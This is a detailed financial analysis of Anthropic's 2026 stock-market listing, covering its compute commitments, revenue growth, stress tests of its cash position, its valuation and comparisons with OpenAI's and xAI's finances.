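Most of these commitments don't yet appear as debts on Anthropic's balance sheet, because the services and leases haven't started. The European Central Bank has warned that such commitments can act like debt anyway, and estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of them in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

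### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

The reported total rose by $377 billion, to $895.4 billion, between the leaked draft and the November 2 amendment. Some of the increase came from new contracts and some from counting more kinds of spending, but the published figures give only a rough split between the two.

New or larger contracts account for at least $60 billion of the increase. SpaceXAI's maximum rose by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by about $10 billion. The true figure is probably much higher, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June 30 through new or amended agreements. If the draft's list ran to the end of June, up to two-thirds of the increase was new spending.

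The remaining third, about $130 billion, would then come from a wider definition. The draft's total covered six partners, but the November total covers all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, including those with smaller suppliers. If the draft's list dates from before June, new contracts account for more of the increase and the wider definition accounts for less.

Anthropic left its own compute total blank, so after the public filing of October 26, journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves. Their totals differed mainly because they counted different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave one of the lower totals. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

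A week later Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. Most of the apparent jump of about $100 billion or more probably came from a more complete count, since the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft hadn't changed and Google's had risen by only $6.8 billion.

The November 10 amendment put comparable commitments at $900.9 billion, $5.5 billion more than eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This last increase was small and almost certainly real. The final prospectus kept the $900.9 billion figure.

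Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute on top of the stated $900.9 billion, EconoTimes reports, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. Most of the additional spending appears to be for TPUs that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031, and the cost will depend on how many arrive and on what terms.

But Anthropic may never have to pay some of the total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the amount subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion. The contracts with SpaceXAI and with Lambda and Nscale, two companies that rent out AI computing capacity, probably account for $200 billion of that. Anthropic may end its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found,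 according to the technology analyst Nick Patience.

That leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily get out of. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts the figure lower, at $441.7 billion, but its tracker covers only $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts. It classes $218 billion as partly cancellable, close to Radar Digital's number, so the two sources differ mainly on the total.

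### What customers have promised

Customers have promised far less. Usage fees bring in most of the revenue, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are sales that customers have agreed to but that the company hasn't yet recorded because it hasn't delivered the service.

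At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10.8 billion in less than two months. That sum is only about 15% of what the company must pay suppliers in the twelve months after September. The timing of revenue is also uncertain, because Anthropic records much of it only when customers use Claude (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026).

Customers may stay even without contracts. Supermarkets sign long leases although no shopper has promised to come back, and this usually works because people keep buying food. Having fixed bills but no committed customers becomes dangerous when demand is hard to predict.

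WeWork is a less comforting precedent. It rented offices on long leases and let them to tenants on short contracts. When it tried to go public in 2019, it owed about $47 billion in future rent and had about $4 billion in committed revenue. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023, after the pandemic had emptied many offices, and used the process to get out of leases.

Anthropic owes about $83 for each dollar that customers have promised, compared with about $12 for WeWork. But WeWork was losing roughly a dollar for every dollar of sales before its attempted listing, whereas Anthropic is close to breaking even. The ratio shows how exposed Anthropic would be to a fall in demand, but it is little help in predicting whether demand will fall.

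So far, Anthropic's customers have been spending more. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, according to Rijo, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. But few of them can have budgeted for such large bills for long, and spending that rose this quickly could also fall quickly.

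Reliance on a few customers adds to the risk. Two customers, which Reuters didn't name, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If either built its own model or moved to a rival, Anthropic would lose a noticeable share of its sales at once, but its minimum payments for compute would stay the same.

Anthropic has been trying to reduce the mismatch between its fixed compute bills and its customers' freedom to leave by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts pass some of the risk on to customers and make revenue more predictable, but the discounts reduce Anthropic's margin.

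### A stress test to the end of 2030

The test sets the $448 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, against revenue that now runs at $68 billion a year. (The amendment of November 10 adds less than $4 billion to the commitments.)

In the table below, revenue starts at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion and grows smoothly over the next 17 quarters. The last column subtracts non-compute costs at 27 cents per dollar of revenue, their third-quarter level excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, which use no cash.

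| Yearly growth | Total revenue to end of 2030 ($bn) | Left after commitments ($bn) | Left after other costs too ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | −160 | −239 |
| 30% | 547 | +99 | −50 |
| 100% | 1,921 | +1,473 | +948 |

Without growth, revenue would cover less than two-thirds of the compute bill. With 30% growth, it would cover all the compute, but Anthropic would still fall short by $50 billion unless it held down other costs, such as salaries. If those costs stayed at their current dollar level, Anthropic would have about $20 billion left over.

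Anthropic could cover all its cash costs if its revenue grew by about 36% a year, reaching an annual rate of about $250 billion by the end of 2030. Compute could then take up to 73% of revenue, but Anthropic would make no cash profit over the period as a whole, and it would still report a loss once share-based pay is counted as a cost. Keeping compute at 58% of revenue over the period would require growth of about 47% a year.

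The surplus at 100% growth is far too high. It is based on Anthropic serving all those customers with the compute it has already ordered, at only 23 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. If compute stayed at 58 cents, the surplus would fall to about $280 billion. Revenue would also have to reach about $1.3 trillion a year by late 2030, so this row is better read as an upper limit.

The commitments include some non-compute spending, so the table may count some costs twice. It also leaves out compute that Anthropic hasn't yet ordered but will probably buy, at least if it grows quickly. These errors push total cost in opposite directions, and neither changes the result for a company that doesn't grow.

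#### The bills in the next twelve months

The payments average $105 billion a year until the end of 2030, but they rise steeply over that period. Sean reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The rest of the $448 billion averages about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. The roughly $450 billion due from 2031 to 2045 averages about $30 billion a year.

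The first increase may be the hardest to absorb. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate, so $69.8 billion is nearly 80% more. If all of it counted as compute expense in 2027, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year to keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue would have to grow by about 24% every quarter, half the third-quarter pace. Slower growth would probably mean operating losses in 2027, even if Anthropic could comfortably pay its bills.

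At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth case near the tenth percentile, meaning that it expects revenue to do better about nine times out of ten. If the company still followed that rule when it signed its compute contracts, it must have thought a revenue shortfall unlikely. But it signed most of them after he said this, as its purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at the end of 2025.

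### What Anthropic could fall back on

Anthropic's most reliable cushion is its cash. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then received about $91.6 billion from the listing before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). The listing raised more than the $79 billion announced at pricing because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies.

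These sums add up to about $250 billion, slightly more than the $239 billion shortfall if revenue doesn't grow. Anthropic could therefore pay its suppliers for more than four years without any revenue growth, not counting another $14.8 billion that it can borrow. It would then have almost nothing left and would still owe about $450 billion.

A fall in revenue would be much worse. If revenue halved immediately and Anthropic's other costs stayed the same, the company would run out of cash in 2029 and be about $130 billion short by the end of 2030. Leaving SpaceXAI would reduce the shortfall to about $40 billion, and deep cuts to staff and other costs might cover the rest.

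Anthropic seems unlikely to go bankrupt in the next few years unless its revenue falls sharply. Money from investors gives it time for revenue to catch up with its compute bill, but doesn't make the business profitable. If revenue never catches up, the shareholders who provided that money will lose money.

Reselling unused capacity could also help, if the contracts allow it. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX suggests there can be a market. Smalera reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had built it to develop its own models.

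If revenue grew by 30% a year and Anthropic resold a quarter of its $448 billion of capacity at half of what it paid, it would get back $56 billion, enough to cover the $50 billion shortfall in the table.

Whether anyone would pay that much depends on why Anthropic had capacity to spare. If its customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more compute and might buy it from Anthropic. But if businesses everywhere were spending less on AI, every lab would be trying to sell capacity at the same time. Some of Anthropic's capacity would be hard to sell even in a good market, because it uses Google's and Amazon's own chips, and many AI developers have written their software for Nvidia's.

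### Suppliers that own shares

Some of the companies Anthropic must pay are also its shareholders. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March. Google also took part in the $26 billion private sale, as did Microsoft, Broadcom and the chip companies AMD, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC. These shareholders have little formal control because Anthropic gives its strategic business partners mainly non-voting shares.

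The suppliers may share the risk. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it. If demanding full payment in a crisis caused Anthropic's shares to fall by 46%, Amazon would lose as much on its stake as the whole contract was worth. It would therefore have good reason to accept a lower minimum or give Anthropic more time, and much more reason than a supplier that owned no shares.

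The other reading is that the investor's money comes back to it. Suppose Google pays Anthropic $10 billion for shares and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud. Google gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of cloud revenue and still owns the shares. In effect it has swapped computing capacity for part of Anthropic, but its accounts show a large and growing customer. If investors then value Anthropic more highly, Google can report a profit on its shares too. Smalera cites a Fortune report that such gains made up about half of Google's and Amazon's recent increase in profit from AI.

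Selling shares to suppliers doesn't inflate Anthropic's operating profit, because the proceeds aren't revenue. But Zinner notes that the suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products. Those purchases do count as revenue, and they may depend partly on the buyers' wish to see Anthropic succeed.

The circular financing comes to $41 billion, made up of Google's $10 billion, another $5 billion that Amazon invested in 2026 and the $26 billion private sale. That is nearly 60% of what Anthropic owes in the twelve months after September, but only 9% of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Suppliers can help Anthropic through a difficult year, but they would have to invest several times as much to replace its customers.

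How much the suppliers could help also depends on their size. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the yearly value of Anthropic's contract equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and about 4% at Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three could renegotiate without much harm to themselves.

The equivalent figure is 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX, and Nscale's contract is worth about 23 times its revenue. A large cut in Anthropic's payments could be a crisis for these companies, whether or not they held shares. Many of them also have lenders to repay. Broadcom has sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips, and investors already demand a yield of about 15% on the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, according to Patience. The argument about shared risk is therefore fairly convincing for the three big cloud companies and weak for most of the others.

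Google and Amazon have also agreed to provide up to $35 billion more, but Anthropic can't count on that money if customers leave. Google's share, up to $20 billion, depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if revenue misses its targets. Amazon will release up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity.

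## Whether demand and prices will hold

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% in the second. Growth probably picked up in October, and even half the third-quarter pace would be more than enough to pay the compute bills due by 2030. But Anthropic's share price depends on several more years of very fast growth, at margins that falling token prices could easily reduce.

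### How sharp the slowdown was

The monthly figures looked worse than the quarterly ones. Anthropic's run rate rose by about a third each month from December 2025 to the end of July 2026, when it reached $65 billion. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026) reported an estimate by the financial blog ZeroHedge that revenue grew by only 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September. Blodget (2026) also concluded in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. Most of the 47% came from growth that had occurred by July.

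But Anthropic's growth has slowed before. Its quarterly revenue, calculated by subtraction from the published totals, grew by 70% to 80% in the third quarter of 2025, about 48% in the fourth, and about 130% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in the latest quarter was hardly slower than in the last quarter of 2025. But a similar percentage is much harder to achieve now because it took $5.4 billion of extra sales, up from about $0.7 billion in that earlier quarter.

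### What might have caused it

Mowshowitz mainly blames the models. He writes that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, that people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Fable, another Claude model, had problems with data retention.

The timing fits Astra better than it fits the older Opus models. Opus 4.8 was already out in early June, near the end of Anthropic's fastest quarter of the year. Rolfes reported then that it scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If customers left because of quality, a stronger rival is the more likely reason, at least for programming.

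Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Growth slowed in the second half of 2025, which gives the idea some support. But growth was slowest in the fourth quarter, so a summer lull can't be the whole explanation.

A shortage of compute is harder to rule out. Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77% in the third quarter, but about half of the bill was for expensive short-term compute. If Anthropic paid a premium of about 50% for it, the amount of compute it received grew by only about 47%. Revenue grew at the same rate, as one would expect if the company was selling everything it could serve.

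There are two reasons to doubt this. In the second quarter, when compute was also short, revenue grew by 144% while the compute bill rose by only 64%. Anthropic also cut prices, which a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to do.

The $600 million in price cuts and discounts that Nolan reported account for only a small part of the slowdown. Without them, the same usage would have produced growth of 52% instead of 47%.

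The most worrying explanation is that the heaviest users have bought about as much as they want. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes Rolfes calling Claude Code the biggest driver of growth, and in his June note he warned of the consequences if business spending on AI coding levelled off. Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, less than a fifth of Anthropic's total at the time. But programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, so coding's share of the total was probably higher.

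Ramp, a business payments company, has some evidence of such a plateau. Its index draws on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses, and spending by the top 1% of AI spenders peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The index isn't limited to Anthropic, so customers moving the same spending to OpenAI would not explain the peak. Customers switching to something cheaper could explain it, though, and Ramp's data may miss large companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider.

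None of these explanations excludes the others. The evidence best supports a combination of stronger rivals and more careful spending by the heaviest users. A lasting plateau fits later events least well.

### The pickup in October

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, the only fourth-quarter sales figure it gave before listing. Ehsan estimated in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026) that it had been $71 billion a month earlier, which would mean it grew 14% in October.

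Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This makes the run rate very sensitive to unusual purchases. A customer who accidentally spent $500 million in those 28 days would add $6.5 billion to it, almost two-thirds of the October increase. The run rate can also include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its usage rules.

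Growth since July is a safer measure than growth in October alone, because it doesn't depend on the September estimate. The rise from $65 billion to $81 billion in three months works out to 7.6% a month, or about 25% a quarter. That is almost exactly the pace Anthropic needs to keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue in 2027, so growth can't slow much without missing that target.

Even if October's pace lasts, growth in quarterly revenue will probably fall again. If the run rate rose 14% a month through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $22 billion, up 28% on the third quarter. If it stayed at $81 billion, revenue would be about $20 billion, up 17%. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and he could be right about the monthly trend even if quarterly growth falls.

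Anthropic gave no forecast in the filing. It did warn that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

### Large customers and tighter budgets

Two customers each supplied about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer Claude alongside models from OpenAI, Google and others.

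If the guess is right, either company could move much of its work elsewhere without ending its relationship with Anthropic. Its users might also move work by choosing another model from a menu. Anthropic would keep some of the revenue if programmers who prefer Claude switched to Claude Code.

To remain at 12% of Anthropic's revenue, each of the two customers would have had to spend about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, seven times what it spent in all of 2025. Such an increase would normally be implausible, but it can't be ruled out because Anthropic's existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

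The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, and more than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This is good evidence of wide demand, but weaker evidence of how revenue is spread among customers. If each of these customers had spent only the minimum for its group, together they would have brought in about $2.9 billion of Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue over those twelve months. A few very large customers could account for much of the rest.

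Some buyers are looking for ways to spend less. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some open models were just as good. In the same article, the finance chief of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks said nobody could make a three- or five-year bet in AI, because another supplier might suddenly leap ahead. Customers who think this way won't want the multi-year contracts that would make Anthropic's revenue safer.

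AI use can keep growing even when budgets tighten. Wallstreetcn describes Ramp data from the autumn showing AI use still growing fast while spending was flat at best, because cheap open models had lowered the average price of a token. This is a serious problem for labs, because more use doesn't bring in more revenue if spending stays flat.

### What falling prices do to profit

Suppose a lab sells 100 units of work for $1 each, and each unit costs 15 cents to serve. The lab has $85 left to pay for training and everything else. If competition halves the price to 50 cents, each unit leaves only 35 cents, so the lab has to sell 243 units to get back to $85. If it sold 200 units, customers would spend the same $100 as before, but the lab would have only $70 left, 18% less.

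The volume it needs depends heavily on the cost of serving:

| Serving cost per unit | Left over per unit before the cut | Left over after the cut | Volume needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | 85 cents | 35 cents | 2.4 times |
| 30 cents | 70 cents | 20 cents | 3.5 times |
| 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents | 11 times |
| 50 cents or more | 50 cents or less | nothing | no volume is enough |

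Anthropic's margin before training was somewhere between 55% and 85% in the first half of 2026, so the company could be in any of the first three rows. With an 85% margin, it could survive prices halving if use kept growing quickly, but with a 55% margin it almost certainly couldn't unless serving its models also became cheaper.

Serving usually does become cheaper. If the cost of serving a unit halved along with the price, the lab would only have to double its sales to earn the same gross profit, whatever its margin had been. If the cost fell from 15 cents to 5, selling 189 units would be enough. A price cut can therefore be good for profit when it comes with a more efficient model, but it usually isn't when a lab makes it only to match a rival. The published $600 million total for Anthropic combines price cuts on new models with contractual discounts and doesn't break them out.

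The extra volume also needs compute. Serving paying customers took about 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Handling 2.4 times the volume on the same hardware would take about 65%, leaving roughly a third for training and everything else. Anthropic would have to buy more compute, serve customers more efficiently or train less.

A smaller price cut with no increase in use would also deepen losses. If Anthropic had charged 10% less for the same work in the third quarter, its revenue would have been $1.7 billion lower and its operating loss about $2.3 billion instead of $567 million.

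#### Why customers still pay more for Claude

Prices are falling. Ornn's index of Anthropic's token prices was at a record low in October, according to Wallstreetcn, which also reported that Meta, Google and Chinese developers of open models were offering deep discounts. But the price cuts Anthropic disclosed lowered its third-quarter revenue by only about 3%. The price of a given level of ability can fall very fast while the best model costs nearly as much as before, because customers keep moving to the newest model.

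A hypothetical example shows why a customer might ignore a much cheaper model. A programming job costs $10 with the best model, which fails 5% of the time, and $2 with an open model, which fails 20% of the time. A person has to repair each failure. Over 100 jobs, the open model saves $800 but causes 15 more failures, so it is cheaper overall only if each repair costs less than about $53, which is less than the cost of an hour of many programmers' time.

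If the open model's failure rate fell to 10%, it would be cheaper whenever repairs cost less than $160. Anthropic would then lose much of the routine work and keep the jobs where mistakes are expensive.

Rolfes adds that an open model doesn't come with the support and connections to other software that large businesses want. These services are probably worth a lot to a bank and very little to a start-up with ten programmers.

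### How much revenue would be enough

The company could pay its compute bills if its revenue grew about 36% a year. It would need considerably faster growth to justify what investors have paid for it.

In June, Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need about $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to be worth $965 billion, its valuation at the time. He assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year in the long run. On those assumptions, a buyer in 2030 would pay about 11 times the yearly free cash flow (1 divided by 9%, the difference between the two rates), or $1.5 trillion. Someone who wanted 12% a year until then could pay about $950 billion in 2026.

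Rolfes put the requirement at $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow. He expected a mature Anthropic to keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. He also assumed gross margins of 40% to 50% after all compute costs. Anthropic has met that condition so far, though the third quarter's 42% is close to the lower limit. Its free cash flow is still below the share Rolfes expected. It was about 21% of revenue in the first half of the year, with some help from the timing of payments.

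At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion if you count shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, and about $1.1 trillion if you count only existing shares. This is why reports of the valuation differ. The table uses Rolfes's ratio of revenue to valuation at other prices. The last column shows how fast revenue would have to grow from October's run rate.

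| | Valuation | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate by New Constructs, October | $144 billion | $50–65 billion | none |
| Funding-round valuation, June | $965 billion | $345–450 billion | 48–60% |
| Offer price, November 18 | about $1.5 trillion | $540–700 billion | 67–80% |
| Share price on December 3 | about $2.2 trillion | $790 billion–1.03 trillion | 86–100% |

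The first row comes from New Constructs, an investment research firm. It thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). New Constructs has its own method, but by Rolfes's arithmetic Anthropic would not need to grow to justify that value. The estimate is very pessimistic for a company that was growing by 25% a quarter, unless its margins collapse.

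The offer price depended on high revenue and high margins. Rolfes's most optimistic case, which assumes margins of 55% or more and up to $500 billion of revenue in 2030, gives a value of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The offer price was inside that range, and the December price was well above it.

Anthropic's own projection supports the offer price better than the December price. Rolfes said July's run rate of $65 billion was a third of the company's projection for 2028, which puts that projection at about $195 billion. Growth of 67% to 80% a year would bring 2028 revenue to between $190 billion and $215 billion, so the projection is near the bottom of that range. The December price would require 2028 revenue of about $230 billion to $260 billion. Investors who paid it were counting on Anthropic to beat its projections, as it has before.

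### The share price since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the $83 offer price, and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Five days after the listing, they fell below the offer price for the first time. One analyst called the drop "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). The shares closed at $81.91 on the day of the drop (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

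Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 that week but recovered quickly, closing at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 3 they traded at about $122, valuing the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). They closed that day up 8.3%, at a record high (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026)).

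Anthropic's market value rose by about $850 billion in little more than a week, as its share price went from a low of $74 to a record $122. That increase is about 24 times the company's revenue for the year to September. Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in that time. Investors changed how much they expected it to earn and how much they were willing to pay for the chance of those earnings. Neither share price is evidence of whether the profits will come.

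A high share price lets Anthropic raise more money from each new share, so it could cover a bad year by selling a smaller stake in the company.

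## Whether Anthropic's figures say anything about other AI labs

Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that a frontier lab can come close to covering its costs, but they are a poor guide to its rivals' finances. OpenAI still lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales in the third quarter. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, gets most of its AI revenue from renting out computers, and Google doesn't report how much it earns from its models.

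### How alike OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2025

Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public in June 2026. His *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The Financial Times verified the figures and, as Gizmodo noted, seemed less alarmed by them than Zitron was.

| 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
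| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.75 |
| Gross margin | 43% | about 40% |

On these measures, Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly in size. Anthropic's loss per dollar of revenue would have been somewhat larger if it had excluded its cloud partners' cut from revenue, as OpenAI does for some partner sales. If that cut were 10% of revenue, the loss would have been about $1.95 per dollar.

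OpenAI's net loss was much larger, at $60.35 billion, and $41.55 billion of that came from the same kind of charge that inflated Anthropic's. Zitron's headline uses $38.53 billion, which is the parent company's share of the net loss. He says OpenAI reached this figure by "removing" costs, but the accounts assign the rest of the loss to outside investors who own part of the group. The charge explains most of the eightfold increase in his headline. OpenAI's operating loss rose about 2.4-fold, while its revenue rose 3.5-fold.

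Serving customers wasn't the main reason for the loss. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes the cost of running its models, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, but its gross margin improved from 28% to 43%. After those costs, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left to pay for everything else. Sales and marketing alone cost $5.73 billion, five times as much as in 2024, and research and development cost another $19.18 billion.

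OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its largest known supplier, were $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. About 62% of those expenses were for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training. Anthropic divided its compute in much the same way.

Some of the money came back to OpenAI. Microsoft paid it $303 million and SoftBank, another large investor, paid it $867 million, together about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, treats the headline figures as resting partly on these dealings with shareholders. Anthropic has a similar problem with the cloud companies that own its shares and buy its models.

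The accounts also give a rare chance to check a lab's forecast. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told investors to expect about $13 billion of sales, $22 billion of spending and a $9 billion loss for the year, according to documents described by Fortune (2025). Sales matched the forecast, but spending was about $12 billion above it. The forecast may have left out share-based pay or counted only cash, which would explain part of the difference. The overrun is still a reason for caution about the rest of the forecast, which projects an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a meaningful profit by 2030.

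### The cost of free users

OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took up 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025. A hypothetical example shows how free users affect a company's margin.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 50 of them pay $20 a month. Each paying user costs $6 a month to serve. Each free user costs 25 cents, because free users ask fewer questions and get a smaller model. Counting only the paying users, the company takes in $1,000 and spends $300, a margin of 70%. The 950 free users cost another $237.50, which lowers the margin to 46%.

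If another 1,000 people sign up and none of them pays, the margin falls to 21%. If 50 of them pay, it stays at 46%. The company needs at least 18 of the 1,000 to pay to cover the cost of serving them all. A business that sells mainly by the token doesn't have this problem, because customers who cost more to serve also pay more.

OpenAI also earns money from free users through advertisements, which it began showing in February 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year. If all of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went on serving users, free users cost it between $3.0 billion and $3.75 billion that year. Advertising at the August rate would cover about a third of that, and the number of free users has probably grown since 2025.

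But free users can't explain most of OpenAI's loss. If they had cost nothing in 2025, the company would still have lost about $17 billion. Even if OpenAI had spent its whole sales and marketing budget on free users and could have saved that too, it would have lost more than $11 billion.

### How far apart they are now

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss still rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. This loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, compared with 3 cents for Anthropic.

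Most of the divergence comes from revenue. Anthropic sold about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. OpenAI sold roughly $22 billion over the same nine months, about 1.7 times its 2025 total. But OpenAI also spends more. Its third-quarter costs were about $20.9 billion excluding share-based pay, compared with $14.5 billion at Anthropic, a figure that also excludes Anthropic's donation programme. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic's revenue that quarter without spending any more, it would still have lost nearly $4 billion.

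OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue is falling, as Anthropic's did in 2025. But between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's costs rose by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic got that figure below a dollar early in 2026, when its revenue more than doubled in a quarter. To do the same, OpenAI would need similar growth or much tighter control of its costs.

OpenAI now has more business customers, the kind who made Anthropic's growth possible. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the third quarter and supply more than half of revenue. If so, they accounted for at least three-quarters of the quarter's growth. Dina also credits new models and aggressive price cuts, so some of those sales may be less profitable than Anthropic's. They haven't yet reduced OpenAI's loss, which suggests that selling to businesses isn't enough by itself to make a lab profitable.

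OpenAI's future bills look larger relative to its revenue, too. AIStockWire's tracker puts signed AI contracts at $1.57 trillion, with 89% of that from OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting the $671.5 billion listed for Anthropic leaves about $725 billion for OpenAI. That is 18 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 10 times for Anthropic on the same tracker.

Investors will have to pay many of those bills if revenue doesn't catch up. OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash, and had adjusted losses of $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026. An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, as 金融界 points out, but losses this large are hard to sustain without new money. OpenAI is preparing for its own share sale, which could come in 2027.

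### xAI and the rent from Anthropic

SpaceX absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. On paper, SpaceX's AI business also looks successful. AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, and SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

Little of SpaceX's AI revenue seems to come from Grok. Most comes from renting data-centre capacity to other developers, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic's rent apparently made up $5.028 billion of the third-quarter total.

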